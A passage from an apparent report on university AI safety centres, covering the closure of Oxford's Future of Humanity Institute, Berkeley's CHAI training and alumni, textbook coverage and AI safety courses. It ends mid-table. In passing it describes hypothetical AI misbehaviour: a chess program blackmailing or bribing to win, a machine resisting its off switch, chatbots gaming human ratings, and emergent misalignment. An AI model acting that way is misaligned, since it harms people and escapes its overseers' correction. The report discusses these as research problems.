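Staff negotiated occasional exceptions to the freeze's ban on hiring, and Open Philanthropy still made a grant for research scholars in 2021. But the institute could no longer count on replacing people who left, and because contracts were so short, people left regularly. A three-year freeze could remove most of its junior researchers, while a department of tenured professors might lose only a few people.

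The freeze also left much of Open Philanthropy's 2018 award unspent. Sandberg blames both the freeze and the faculty's limited capacity to handle recruitment, which suggests the institute was already struggling to spend the award before 2020.

Staff tried to bypass the faculty by asking Open Philanthropy to make the case for more autonomy to the vice-chancellor, who runs the university. Staff told Ough that this was poorly received. That is understandable, since a large donor was asking a university to change how it governed its own employees.

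The governance team left Oxford in 2021 and became an independent non-profit, the Centre for the Governance of AI. Sandberg says it left to escape the faculty's restrictions. It could then hire people and accept donations on its own authority, but it gave up the protection and prestige of a university.

Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had led the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. The programme brought young researchers to the institute for two years and could not continue for long without new recruits. In his resignation letter, Cotton-Barratt praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but criticised his management, writing that Bostrom delegated badly, put too little effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of the institute's relationship with the university. He sent the letter to staff and some allies, and it later reached the faculty, though not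 through him. Bostrom told Ough that the letter was well meant but had set the institute back administratively by about a year.

Tanya Singh, who had held several senior administrative posts and sometimes worked 22 hours a day, left in June 2022. By then the institute had shrunk back to its size when she arrived in 2017. The faculty sent a part-time administrator who covered a fraction of her hours.

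### Bostrom's 1996 email

On 9 January 2023 Bostrom published an apology for an email he had sent to a transhumanist mailing list in 1996, when he was 23. Transhumanists hope to use technology to radically improve human bodies and minds. In the email he claimed that Black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur to describe how most people would hear that claim. The philosopher Émile Torres had found the email, and Bostrom released it himself after learning that Torres was likely to publish it.

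In his apology, Bostrom called the email "disgusting" and repudiated it. But he also discussed differences in cognitive ability between groups. He wrote that unequal access to education, food and health care could contribute to them, and that he was not an expert on whether genes did too. Some of his staff disapproved of the apology, and one former member called it "insensitive".

Torres criticises longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and took the email and the apology as evidence that eugenics lay behind that view. The student newspaper Cherwell's report, *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, takes its headline from Torres's description of the institute's work.

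The university suspended Bostrom during an investigation and forbade him to contact his colleagues or do any work for the institute. According to a former member, the university would not discuss the institute's future with staff because that was a matter for the director, Bostrom. In August 2023 a university representative told Bostrom that the university did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere. He then returned to his duties.

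### The closure

During these years senior staff looked for ways to save the institute. They considered having a chief executive manage it while Bostrom directed the research. They also discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, transferring to physics, or leaving the university as the governance team had done. Talks with the physicists failed, and some staff suspected the philosophers of sabotaging the plan, though Ough reports no evidence for this. Leaving Oxford was the only option that did not depend on another part of the university, but staff were reluctant to give up the connection.

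In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. In March 2024 a university IT worker told Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, that the institute was closing and that he would have to return his computer. The institute closed on 16 April 2024. Bostrom told Asterisk that he wished he had "pulled the plug" himself in 2019 or 2020.

### Who was responsible

Former staff mostly blame the faculty. All those Ough interviewed for Asterisk believed the freezes were meant to throttle the institute, and several said relations had worsened after a new faculty chair arrived in 2018. The chair declined to comment. These accounts are consistent and detailed, but they all come from one side, and the faculty has never published its own version.

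Some former members think the institute caused much of the trouble itself. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that during his time there it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". He left for Cambridge well before the 2018 award, so the friction began before the rapid growth that followed the award. Most of the offences were petty. Staff used Gmail instead of the university's email system and travelled without filling in risk assessments. The institute once forgot to cancel a SIM card it had bought for a visitor, and the faculty paid the monthly charges.

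Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, told Ough that Bostrom had led autocratically and overridden signs that something was wrong. She thinks stubbornness can be good in a philosopher but bad in the head of an institute with political problems to manage.

In his final report, Sandberg concedes much of this, and the concession is more credible because he otherwise takes the institute's side. He writes that it "did not invest enough in university politics", and that staff several times caused serious offence or confusion in other parts of Oxford because they misjudged how people would take their messages. He also thinks the institute kept its informal structure for too long as it grew. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, an online discussion of the closure, quotes a gentler explanation from him, in which he compares Oxford to a coral reef full of holes where colourful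 fish could hide, and the institute to a fish that "grew too big for its hole".

The university's much shorter public explanation was that it regularly considered the best structures for its research and had decided, after doing so, to close the institute. A spokesperson told Cherwell that the decision had been "difficult" and thanked the researchers for their contribution. Bostrom says the university told him more specifically that it lacked the operational capacity to manage the institute. He also asked whether the email had played a part, and says the university told him it had not. Oxford has not contradicted his account.

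A shortage of administrators explains the freeze better than the closure. In 2020 the faculty was handling an institute with dozens of staff and steady new appointments. By late 2023 there was much less to manage, and Open Philanthropy had already shown it would help pay administrative costs. Capacity may still have been the real reason for the closure if the faculty thought even a small institute took too much of its time.

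The email cannot have caused the freeze, because it became public more than two years later, and Cotton-Barratt's letter also came too late. Either could have affected the final decision, which the faculty made only a few months after the university finished investigating Bostrom. Whatever the university's motives, the suspension harmed the institute by leaving it without a director to negotiate for it during much of 2023.

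The closure seems to have had more to do with how the institute worked and what it produced than with dislike of its subject. Within four months, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff and a stronger interest in classical philosophy. Niel Bowerman, the institute's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, said that the faculty's "currency" was papers in prestigious journals, while the institute's was "cool ideas that could improve the world".

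In a eulogy at a farewell gathering in an Oxford pub, Toby Ord called the institute's closure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than it needed. That is probably the fairest verdict. Bostrom might have kept the faculty's goodwill if he had been more patient, and the faculty might have put up with him if it had been more flexible.

### The Global Priorities Institute

Bowerman's explanation implies that an institute with similar interests and more conventional publications should have done better in the same faculty. Oxford had such an institute, the Global Priorities Institute, which opened in 2018 to study how people can do the most good, using philosophy, economics and psychology.

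Both institutes had offices in Trajan House and shared a major donor. Open Philanthropy gave the Global Priorities Institute £2,065,000 for running costs through the charity Effective Ventures Foundation, and another £2,395,000 through the charity and the university. William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, worked at the Global Priorities Institute, as did Thorstad and Tarsney, two of the philosophers who questioned Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis.

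Its output looked much more like that of an ordinary department. Its researchers published in *Ethics*, *Noûs* and other leading philosophy journals, even on subjects such as how to design an AI agent that will let people shut it down. It held 20 academic workshops, and people from its training programme for future economics doctoral students went on to Stanford, MIT and Chicago.

Its directors also had conventional academic careers. The first was Hilary Greaves, an Oxford philosopher. Vivalt wrote in *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute* that she was taking leave from the University of Toronto to succeed Greaves and would return each autumn to teach. She therefore had another university post if the institute failed.

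The Global Priorities Institute closed at the end of July 2025, about fifteen months after Bostrom's institute. In 2024, its respectable publications seemed to have protected it. Asterisk called it "less zany" than Bostrom's institute and more "academically legible", and pointed out that it had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy. Its farewell page lists dozens of publications but gives no reason for the closure.

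Both institutes had effective altruist staff and money from Open Philanthropy, so neither factor can by itself explain why Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute in 2024 but kept the Global Priorities Institute open. The comparison no longer supports the idea that an institute can secure its future by publishing in the right journals, because the Global Priorities Institute lasted seven years, twelve fewer than the institute that supposedly should have copied it. Without a stated reason for its closure, it is impossible to tell whether the faculty, the donors or the researchers ended it, and it would be a mistake to assume that Oxford's bureaucracy was the cause again.

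### Berkeley's arrangement

The Center for Human-Compatible AI fit into its host university much more easily. It is part of Berkeley's AI research laboratory, where others do the same kind of work, and its director, Russell, is a tenured professor of computer science. A computer science department already recruits machine learning researchers, manages large technical grants and deals with technology companies, so the center rarely asks administrators for anything unfamiliar. It also publishes at the same conferences as the rest of the department.

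The center could also get short-term staff from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative instead of the university. An outside charity helped the Oxford institute too, but only with administrative costs, and the faculty still controlled its researchers' contracts.

The Berkeley case is weak evidence that a better manager could have saved Bostrom's institute, because the two centres differ in country, discipline and size as well as leadership. It does suggest that a centre faces fewer difficulties when its host university would have hired many of the same people anyway. Cambridge took a different approach in 2023 and moved its centres into a new institute that was interdisciplinary from the start.

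A better test would be a computer science department that hosted a group of philosophers and forecasters like Bostrom's, or a philosophy faculty that hosted a technical group like Russell's. Neither case occurs among the five groups.

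## Students, fellows and faculty appointments

The people a centre trains can carry on its research even if the centre closes. Those who become professors matter most, because they can take doctoral students, some of whom become professors too. The five groups offered very different training, and only some of it led towards professorships.

### Berkeley's doctorates, fellowships and internships

The Berkeley center trained many of its researchers through ordinary doctorates. Russell reported roughly 25 doctoral students in 2022. They had to gain admission to a Berkeley graduate programme, and CHAI's *Work With Us* states that the center cannot review their applications. Graduates earned a doctorate from a leading university, which would keep its value if the center closed or employers lost interest in alignment.

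The center's postdoctoral fellowships last two years and can be extended to three. Candidates need a doctorate in a technical subject and a record of good publications, but they don't need to have worked on controlling AI before, so the fellowships can bring in experts from other fields. Karthika Mohan, for example, joined as a postdoctoral researcher after studying causal inference at UCLA.

Internships were the quickest way to join CHAI. They typically lasted 12 to 16 weeks and paid $5,000 a month in Berkeley or $3,500 remotely, according to the 2023 advertisement *CHAI Internship Applications Are Open (Due Nov 13)*. The center wanted students, researchers and software engineers with strong technical skills who hoped to move into AI safety. Most projects lead to a workshop paper with the intern as first author, according to *CHAI 2026 Internship Opportunities*, and such a paper helps with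 applications to doctoral programs. CHAI (2024) also advertised policy internships for students who wanted to learn how to turn policy goals into technical requirements.

Doctoral students do much of the mentoring at CHAI, which lets the center take more interns than its professors could supervise. At least six of the ten mentors in one of CHAI's lists are doctoral students. One of them, Julian Yocum, had been an intern before starting a doctorate. CHAI's *Our People* lists about 60 former interns, and at least four interns have gone on to doctorates at Berkeley.

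### Training at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT

Sandberg recalls that applicants for jobs at the Oxford institute often seemed too narrowly focused and had little interest in linking their research to other people's. The two-year Research Scholars Programme, which began in 2018, was meant to fix this. It did not award a degree, so scholars without a doctorate would still need one for most academic jobs.

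The institute's doctoral scholarships avoided this problem because the university awarded the students' degrees in the usual way. For example, the institute funded Joar Skalse, who studied machine learning at Oxford and later worked with Krueger.

Few people could expect to stay at the institute for long. Sandberg roughly estimated that it offered to extend 30% of first contracts. That figure covers everyone it hired, not just the scholars, and does not include how many accepted. He thinks the short contracts favoured people who loved the work over careerists. They probably also favoured people who could manage without knowing where they would be working in two years.

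The Cambridge centres mainly offered postdoctoral posts, which provided a salary and time to publish, but postdoctoral researchers usually can't be a doctoral student's main supervisor. Students who wanted a doctorate in technical alignment were more likely to find a supervisor in engineering, at least until Krueger left. Some students had outside funding. Usman Anwar, a Cambridge doctoral student working on alignment, received fellowships from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute, according to ERA Fellowship's *2024 Mentors*.

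Tegmark's students took ordinary MIT degrees and learned mostly by doing interpretability research. Some moved between MIT and Berkeley. Eric Michaud was an undergraduate at Berkeley and worked on interpreting reward functions as an intern at the center before starting a doctorate in Tegmark's group. Subhash Kantamneni was a master's student with Tegmark when Berkeley accepted him for a doctorate in 2025, according to SCAI's *Subhash Kantamneni* (2025).

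### Where Berkeley's alumni work

Sandberg writes that the Oxford institute's junior researchers "have gone on to great things", but he does not list their jobs. CHAI, at Berkeley, names 22 alumni and describes what they do. By those descriptions, five hold faculty posts, five work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, five work at nonprofits concerned with AI safety, and seven do other things.

At least one of the descriptions is out of date. Alex Turner, a former postdoctoral fellow, no longer works at Google DeepMind. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he says he left over the company's contract with the US military. Rohin Shah was still there in July 2026, when he and Farquhar described their safety team's research in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026).

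The table divides the 22 by what they did at Berkeley and moves Turner to "other".

| Role at Berkeley | Faculty post | OpenAI or Google DeepMind | Safety nonprofit | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctoral student | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| Postdoctoral researcher | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Engineer, administrator or undergraduate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 5 | 8 | 22 |

A third of the doctoral students now work at safety nonprofits, more than in faculty posts or at the two AI companies. The "other" column includes some people at large technology companies, such as Smitha Milli at Meta and Cody Wild at Google.

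CHAI's list also leaves out some people who could reasonably be on it. *CHAI Progress Report May 2022* (Russell, 2023) names Andrea Bajcsy, now a professor at Carnegie Mellon, among the center's recent graduates. Scott Emmons, who did a doctorate with Russell and now works at Google DeepMind, appears among the center's affiliates instead. Adding both would bring the total to 17 doctoral students, with four in faculty posts and five at the two companies.

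The interns are a much larger omission. They outnumber the alumni by almost three to one, but CHAI lists them separately and mostly describes what they were doing when they arrived. It still lists Beth Barnes, an intern in 2017, as a researcher at OpenAI, though she has since founded METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do.

More of the center's alumni first took academic jobs than the current list shows. Russell's 2022 and 2023 reports name ten people who finished doctorates or postdoctoral posts and moved on. Six of them initially stayed in universities, three as professors and three as postdoctoral researchers. Two of those postdoctoral researchers have since left, Vael Gates for a nonprofit and Thomas Krendl Gilbert for a company.

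### The five professors

Five faculty posts do not amount to five new alignment groups. Alignment is the main subject of only one.

| Professor | University | Does the group work on alignment? | Does it train students in alignment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | Yes, as its main subject | Yes |
| Dorsa Sadigh | Stanford | Partly, through robots that learn from people | In related methods |
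| Jaime Fernández Fisac | Princeton | Partly, alongside robot safety | Yes, some |
| Erdem Biyik | University of Southern California (USC) | Partly, through robots that learn from people | In related methods |
| Karthika Mohan | Oregon State | It is one of Mohan's interests | Unclear |

Hadfield-Menell is now an associate professor and runs MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. Its members study what happens inside AI models, how models learn from human feedback, and how society can oversee them. They also work on policy questions, such as how companies' choices affect the misuse of video deepfakes.

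The Algorithmic Alignment Group has continued the research on assistance games that Hadfield-Menell began at Berkeley. Its work includes a 2025 paper on "open-universe" assistance games, in which nobody has listed the possible goals of the person being helped in advance. The paper's first author, Rachel Ma, is a doctoral student in the group. Stephen Casper, a former intern at the Berkeley center, was another of Hadfield-Menell's doctoral students in 2024.

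Sadigh develops methods for robots to interact safely with people and adapt to them. Stanford's page *Dorsa Sadigh* lists three doctoral students as her dissertation advisees and five more as co-advisees. She is on partial leave until May 2027. An AI safety group at Stanford includes her in its list, *Our People*. Her research overlaps with alignment because a robot has to work out what people want before it can help them, but a student could learn a lot about that from her without working on the control of highly capable AI.

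Biyik was one of Sadigh's doctoral students at Stanford. He then spent about a year at Berkeley as a postdoctoral researcher before moving to USC, where he and his students study how robots can learn from different kinds of human feedback. Stanford deserves at least as much credit as the Berkeley center for his appointment.

As part of his doctoral research, Fisac worked with colleagues to make assistance games more realistic. They modelled a person who makes mistakes but tries to teach, and a robot that accounts for this. Their results suggested that such robots worked better with people. Fisac joined Princeton in July 2021, hoping that work on safe robots would also help with long-term AI safety.

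His group has since worked on chatbots as well. In 2025 Fisac, his doctoral student Kaiqu Liang and their colleagues proposed that people rate a chatbot's advice only after seeing a simulation of what might happen if someone followed it. This could make it harder for a model to earn a high rating with advice that merely sounds good.

Mohan works mainly on causal inference, which uses data to determine what causes what. CHAI also lists AI safety among her interests, but this is weak evidence that Oregon State students can train in AI alignment under her.

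It is not clear who will eventually succeed Russell at Berkeley. CHAI lists two assistant professors among its main faculty: Emma Pierson, who studies inequality and healthcare, and Serina Chang, who works on public health and social science. Steinhardt, an associate professor at Berkeley who does work on alignment, is only an affiliate of the center. Students at Berkeley can still find a supervisor in alignment, but the center's next generation of professors may have broader interests than Russell's.

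### Nonprofits founded by former students

While finishing a doctorate at Berkeley, Adam Gleave founded FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies AI safety and runs events and training programmes for other researchers. Gates, another of the center's former doctoral students, is now FAR.AI's head of community. Dan Hendrycks, who finished his doctorate in 2022, co-founded and directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works to reduce risks from AI through research and campaigns.

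Some of these nonprofits now train people too. The Center for AI Safety's *Research Engineer Intern (Summer 2026)* offers a stipend of $9,000 to $19,200. The pay is comparable to the university center's 2023 terms, under which an intern would have earned about $14,000 to $18,000 for 12 to 16 weeks in Berkeley. But the nonprofit looks for applicants who have already co-authored a paper at a top machine learning conference, which few people manage without help from a university or company.

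Former staff of the university groups also work in separate training schemes. Daniel Filan, who did a doctorate with Russell, is a research manager at MATS, which pairs new AI safety researchers with experienced mentors. Owain Evans, formerly of the Oxford institute, now leads a research group in Berkeley and mentors through MATS and Astra, a similar programme. Both offer funding and office space, much as the Research Scholars Programme did at Oxford.

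A nonprofit cannot award a doctorate, however, so it still relies on universities for anyone who needs one, including most future professors.

### How much credit the centres deserve

Some of the center's best-known alumni began their doctorates at Berkeley before it opened. Sadigh started in 2012, and Hadfield-Menell and Fisac started in 2013. They are the only former doctoral students on the alumni list with faculty posts. Hadfield-Menell and his advisers released their paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning in June 2016, two months before the center opened. The center therefore deserves little credit for attracting these students, although Russell and the computer science department deserve credit for their training.

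At least eight of the 15 doctoral students on the list started in 2016 or earlier, so they must have applied to Berkeley before the center opened.

Shah started his doctorate in 2014, working on program synthesis, or getting computers to write programs. He joined the center in his fourth year, after becoming convinced that it was important to build safe AI. The center therefore may not have persuaded him, but it gave him supervisors and colleagues in his new subject, and he didn't have to leave Berkeley. That is close to what Open Philanthropy had hoped for when it funded a center instead of separate projects.

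Others were already interested in AI safety when they arrived. Filan had published research in 2016 on whether an AI might change its own goals. Steven Wang, a research engineer, became interested after reading a career guide from 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist charity. The internships were designed for people who already wanted to work on safety, so an intern's later career in the field is weak evidence that the internship changed their plans. The later careers of postdoctoral fellows with no background in the subject would be better evidence of a centre's influence.

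Several organisations could also count the same person as a success. As a student at Cambridge, Barnes co-founded a society affiliated with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. She also worked at DeepMind, the Berkeley centre and OpenAI before founding METR. If all four organisations counted her, a combined total would include her four times.

Research projects are also hard to credit to a single university. Lauro Langosco was already studying the kind of failure shown in his coin experiment with Krueger when he was an intern at Berkeley, so Berkeley and Krueger's university can each take some credit for his training.

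Fellowships from outside the center also paid for some of its students' work. Cassidy Laidlaw, who led the Minecraft project, had a fellowship from the US Department of Defense. Aly Lidayan won one from the Hertz Foundation, and Karim Abdel Sadek has one for research on cooperative AI. Dividing the center's grants by its number of graduates would therefore give a misleading cost per researcher trained.

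A fairer test would compare applicants who narrowly won a place with those who narrowly missed one. If 60% of those narrowly accepted as interns were working on alignment five years later, compared with 50% of those narrowly rejected, the internship might have made the difference for about one intern in ten. The real gap could be much larger or smaller. Counting only the alumni who work on alignment would credit the internship with all 60%.

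## AI textbooks and university courses

Most people who study AI never do a doctorate or an internship at a research centre. If they learn about the field's risks at all, they are more likely to do so from a textbook or a course. Russell had an advantage over the other four authors in reaching these students, because he had already co-written the best-known textbook on AI.

### *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*

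Russell and Norvig define AI in the third edition (2010) of *Artificial Intelligence* as the study of agents that receive information from their environment and act on it. The designer supplies the goal, and the book is about how to achieve it.

The fourth edition of *Artificial Intelligence* (2020) changes the goal of the field. In the opening chapter, Russell and Norvig write that people should want machines "to pursue our objectives", and that a machine should know it is uncertain what those objectives are. They show that danger can arise even in chess, where the objective is part of the game. A program that could reason beyond the board might blackmail its opponent, or bribe the audience to rustle while the opponent was thinking. They call this a logical result of making winning the only objective. By contrast, a self-driving car whose only goal was safety would never leave the garage.

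The table compares the space each edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* gives to these subjects. For the fourth edition, section numbers follow the American version, and page counts come from the table of contents of the global version, which numbers some chapters differently.

| Subject | Third edition | Fourth edition |
|---|---|---|
| Risks and benefits, in the introduction | No section | Section 1.5, 3 pages |
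| Unknown preferences and the off switch | No section | Section 16.7, 4 pages |
| Assistance games | No section | Part of chapter 18 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | No section | Section 22.6, 3 pages |
| Ethics and risks | Section 26.3, 6 pages | Section 27.3, 19 pages |
| What happens if AI succeeds | Section 27.4, 2 pages | No section |

The listed sections grew from 8 pages to 29, not counting assistance games. That is still less than 3% of the main text, and the long section on ethics also covers weapons, surveillance, bias and jobs. Section 16.7, which now discusses the off switch, was about expert systems in the third edition. Anca Dragan, one of the Berkeley center's founding investigators, joined the contributing writers, and the robotics chapter gained seven pages on humans and robots.

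Russell and Norvig admit that "almost all of the technical material" still assumes a fixed objective, because almost all AI research does. A student who reads the whole book will therefore learn dozens of ways to pursue a known goal but only a few ways to act when the goal is unknown.

Some readers who worried about AI risk disliked the new material. The introduction states that a machine has an incentive to let people switch it off "if and only if" it is uncertain about their objective. In an online discussion, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach (4th edition) on the Alignment Problem*, one reader objected that a designer could reward a machine for shutting down. Another replied that the claim was true in the book's example, in which a robot decides whether to book an expensive hotel.

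Even there, as in the off-switch game, the robot gains by asking only if it thinks the booking might be bad.

### Adoption figures

The book was popular long before it covered alignment in much depth. Over 600 universities in 60 countries had adopted the first edition, according to the publisher's page for the second, InformIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2003). By the third edition, the book's website listed more than 1,000 schools. In *CHAI 2020 Progress Report*, Russell (2020) put the number at almost 1,500 universities in 135 countries and cited a 2016 survey in *Nature* that found the book was the most widely adopted of roughly 80,000 computer science textbooks.

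Russell wrote that the new edition "ensures" that current and future students understand the importance of reducing AI's risks. One participant in the online discussion predicted that everyone who earned a computer science degree from then on would know there was a problem.

The adoption figures don't support either claim. Russell gave his total in September 2020, five months after the fourth edition came out, so most of those universities must have chosen the book in an earlier edition. Courses that use the book also may not teach all of it. In the preface to the third edition, Russell and Norvig estimate that each chapter takes about a week of lectures and the whole book takes two semesters, and they suggest using selected chapters for a one-semester course. The fourth edition has 28 chapters, so at that pace a 14-week course would have to leave out half of them, and the chapter on ethics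 and safety is the second to last.

Many computer science students get even less time. Muzny, Ithier and colleagues note in *Mapping AI Programs in the U.S* (2026) that the field's main curriculum guidelines recommend 12 core hours on AI out of 270. At three hours a week, those 12 hours would cover about four chapters.

Students will probably encounter the warning about badly chosen objectives in Chapter 1, if at all, because teachers are more likely to assign an introduction than a section on unknown preferences 550 pages later. They may therefore learn that a badly chosen objective is dangerous without learning any of the mathematics Russell proposed in response. The undergraduate course Russell taught with Dawn Song at Berkeley in spring 2021 ended with a lecture on the future of AI. *The Future of AI*, his slides for the lecture, quotes Alan Turing's expectation that machines would eventually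 take control.

### Other textbooks

Machine learning textbooks have moved unevenly in the same direction. *Deep Learning* (2016), by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, was a standard introduction to neural networks and had no chapter on safety. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) ends with a chapter on ethics whose first topic is value alignment. David Poole and Alan Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, one of the main rivals to Russell and Norvig's textbook, still defines AI as the study of intelligent computational agents, much as Russell and Norvig did in 2010, though its third edition includes a chapter on social impact.

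Dan Hendrycks, the Berkeley graduate who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote a textbook on AI risks, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024). It begins with ways AI could cause a catastrophe, then draws on other fields, including safety engineering, the study of complex systems, and the theory of why groups fail to cooperate. It requires little technical background, so it suits a course open to students of law or politics, but it isn't enough on its own for readers who want to train safer models.

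### Courses at Berkeley and Cambridge

Russell and Dragan taught a graduate course called Human-Compatible AI in spring 2016, a few months before the Berkeley center opened. Jaime Fernández Fisac, now a professor at Princeton, became interested in the center's work through that course. In 2018, Russell and Andrew Critch taught a second graduate course, on the safety and control of artificial general intelligence.

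Russell taught the third course, Foundations for Beneficial AI, in spring 2020 with the philosophers Lara Buchak and Wesley Holliday and the economist Shachar Kariv. Russell describes its main subject as how to make decisions on behalf of many people, so it made sense to have philosophers and an economist help teach it. The course was hard to repeat because it needed four professors from three departments.

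Cambridge's Leverhulme centre launched a part-time Master of Studies in AI Ethics and Society in 2021, mainly for people who already had jobs, and later a full-time MPhil in the ethics of AI, data and algorithms. These degrees cover ethics, policy and the effects of AI on society, and do not train people to build aligned systems.

### Newer safety courses

Students at several other universities can now take AI safety for credit. Stanford offered an introductory course for undergraduates in autumn 2024. In the second week, according to the course schedule (Stanford, 2024), students studied reward functions and how to encode human preferences. Later topics included interpretability and ways of testing models. Students took weekly quizzes and finished with a project, which could be an experiment, a review of earlier research or a set of policy recommendations.

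Peter Henderson's advanced seminar at Princeton met for almost three hours a week in spring 2025. The course page, Princeton University's *COS 598A* (2025), includes the question of how to ensure that AI systems are "aligned with the intention of their builder". This aim is narrower than Russell's, because a system could follow its builder's intentions perfectly and still harm everyone else.

Harvard's first AI safety course followed in autumn 2025, with 65 students. Its professor, the computer scientist Boaz Barak, wrote in *AI Safety Course Intro Blog* (2025) that it would focus on measurement and scale, because researchers have often been able to improve what they could measure. Safety is harder to measure than most things because it can depend on a system's worst behaviour rather than its average.

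In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak calls the course a "tasting menu". It covered training methods, attacks that get around a model's safeguards, economic effects and regulation, each of which could fill a course of its own. A different group of students ran an experiment for each lecture, and everyone did a small project and a larger final one. Barak worried that students learned less when lectures became too philosophical and there was too little practical work.

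Harvard's first AI safety course seems to have been popular with the students who chose to take it. In Harvard's official evaluation (2025), 35 students gave it an average overall rating of 4.43 out of 5, compared with 3.99 for the department. These ratings don't measure how much the students learned. In *Reflections on TA-ing Harvard's first AI safety course*, the head teaching assistant urged other universities to start similar courses and shared materials to help them.

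Students on *CS 690S*, the University of Massachusetts Amherst's alignment course, may use generative AI for all their work except the quizzes. The course therefore gives 20% of the marks to short quizzes in class, which students should be able to pass without revision if they did the homework without relying too heavily on AI. Other marks come from programming assignments and written criticism of the readings.

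Two of the most recent courses are in Germany and Canada. In summer 2026, three instructors taught *AI Safety* at the University of Tübingen. The course covered language models and AI agents through lectures and exercises, and was worth six credits towards a master's degree. For 2026–27, the Fields Institute, a mathematics institute in Toronto, offers *Mathematics for AI Safety* through its Fields Academy. Several universities share this graduate course, which has no formal prerequisites and is graded entirely on a final project.

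### Where the material comes from

The university centres contributed many of the problems these courses discuss. One week of the Fields course is about power-seeking, instrumental goals and corrigibility, which Bostrom and Armstrong worked on at Oxford. The course's syllabus also recommends Hendrycks's textbook.

Companies contributed many of the methods taught in these courses. The computer scientist Roger Grosse spent about half of a winter 2024 course at the University of Toronto on techniques for large language models. Its listed topics include reinforcement learning from human feedback, interpretability, and how people could supervise models more capable than themselves. Researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much of the early work on these topics. Grosse also planned to cover ways to combine language models with social choice theory, the study of group decisions. Russell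 and his colleagues taught similar material in 2020.

The Harvard course was linked to OpenAI through Barak, who works there part-time. In *Learnings from AI safety course so far*, Barak says he wanted a range of speakers but found it easier to get them from OpenAI. He also knew more about the company's work, such as its model spec, which sets out how its models should behave. One reader was surprised that speakers from elsewhere were harder to get, because other AI safety programmes had attracted them from across the field.

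Nonprofits are a third source of reading. When Barak asked for ideas before the course, one reader's list in *Call for suggestions* included the forecast *AI 2027*, a METR paper on the length of tasks AI can complete, project proposals from Redwood Research, and open problems in "emergent misalignment". In emergent misalignment, training a model to do one narrow bad thing makes it behave badly in general. Owain Evans and his colleagues discovered this after Evans left Oxford. These were only suggestions, but they show how much of the recent reading comes from outside universities.

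Companies have the most capable models, and nonprofits can publish a report without waiting for a journal, so a course that avoided their work would quickly become out of date. But students may learn to see safety as the set of problems companies have chosen to work on, which is a good reason to keep some of the older, more abstract material.

### Student groups and online courses

Students and volunteers often started teaching alignment before university departments did. Richard Ngo, a former DeepMind researcher, wrote a curriculum called AGI Safety Fundamentals, and organisers from Cambridge's effective altruism community began running it as an online course in 2021. They later founded BlueDot Impact, a nonprofit that teaches alignment and governance to small groups online.

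Student groups run similar courses on campus. At MIT, MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026) is an eight-week reading group that covers badly chosen rewards, deceptive models, technical fixes and policy. Experienced students lead the weekly discussions, and participants do no work between meetings. Busy first-year students can easily join, but they cannot learn to run a serious experiment this way.

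Berkeley's DeCal programme, in which students teach other students for university credit, includes an introductory course on AI safety with two or three small coding projects. Hendrycks recorded lectures for an online course on machine learning safety for people who already knew some deep learning.

These courses depend on enthusiasts, who graduate or move on. But the courses' reading lists can change within weeks, while Muzny and colleagues estimate that university approval for a new AI degree can take one to two years.

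### How many universities teach alignment?

The closest thing to a census of undergraduate AI programmes seems to be a survey by Muzny and colleagues, who used software and human checkers to study 569 American institutions. Of these institutions, which produce 86% of the country's computer science graduates, 249 had at least one AI programme by April 2026.

The researchers could analyse the requirements of 66 AI majors and 87 minors. Of these, 25 majors (37.9%) and 21 minors (24.1%) required an AI ethics course, while 77% of the majors required a machine learning course.

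These figures are not even a rough measure of alignment teaching. An ethics course might cover only privacy and bias, and an optional course on alignment would not be counted. The survey also leaves out graduate courses, where much of the teaching happens.

In *About This Course*, Grosse informally estimated that, as of early 2024, his was only the fifth regular course on alignment at a major university, and that three of the other four were less than six months old. Berkeley alone had run three graduate courses on closely related subjects by 2020, so he must have missed some or used a stricter definition.

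In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) compared six courses and programmes from the United States and Britain with three from Japan, a selection they describe as illustrative. The Japanese ones concentrated on ethics and gave students less practice in testing systems for failures. Such comparisons depend heavily on judgement. For example, Tan and colleagues credit a Princeton seminar in their text with coding projects that repeat or extend safety research, but rate its technical practice as "limited" in their table.

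They also taught a seven-week course of their own, with no programming, to 35 students in Japan. Of the 19 students who answered a survey, about 84% reported learning to reason about ethics and safety at least somewhat, and two reported not learning this at all.

Counting that course, this section has described eight safety courses with university instructors outside Berkeley. Seven are mainly for graduate students, and all those with a known date ran in 2024 or later. This suggests that alignment is still mostly an advanced option that a computer science undergraduate can easily miss, though eight courses that are easy to find online are not a fair sample of the world's universities. Muzny and colleagues could help settle the question because their software already collects course requirements, but they would need to add a category for alignment and include electives.

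## Moves from the centres to AI companies and governments

Students of AI safety now read a lot of company research, some of it written by people who once worked at the university centres. The table lists ten researchers from Oxford, Berkeley and MIT who took jobs at frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

| Researcher | At the centre | Moves | Latest known post |
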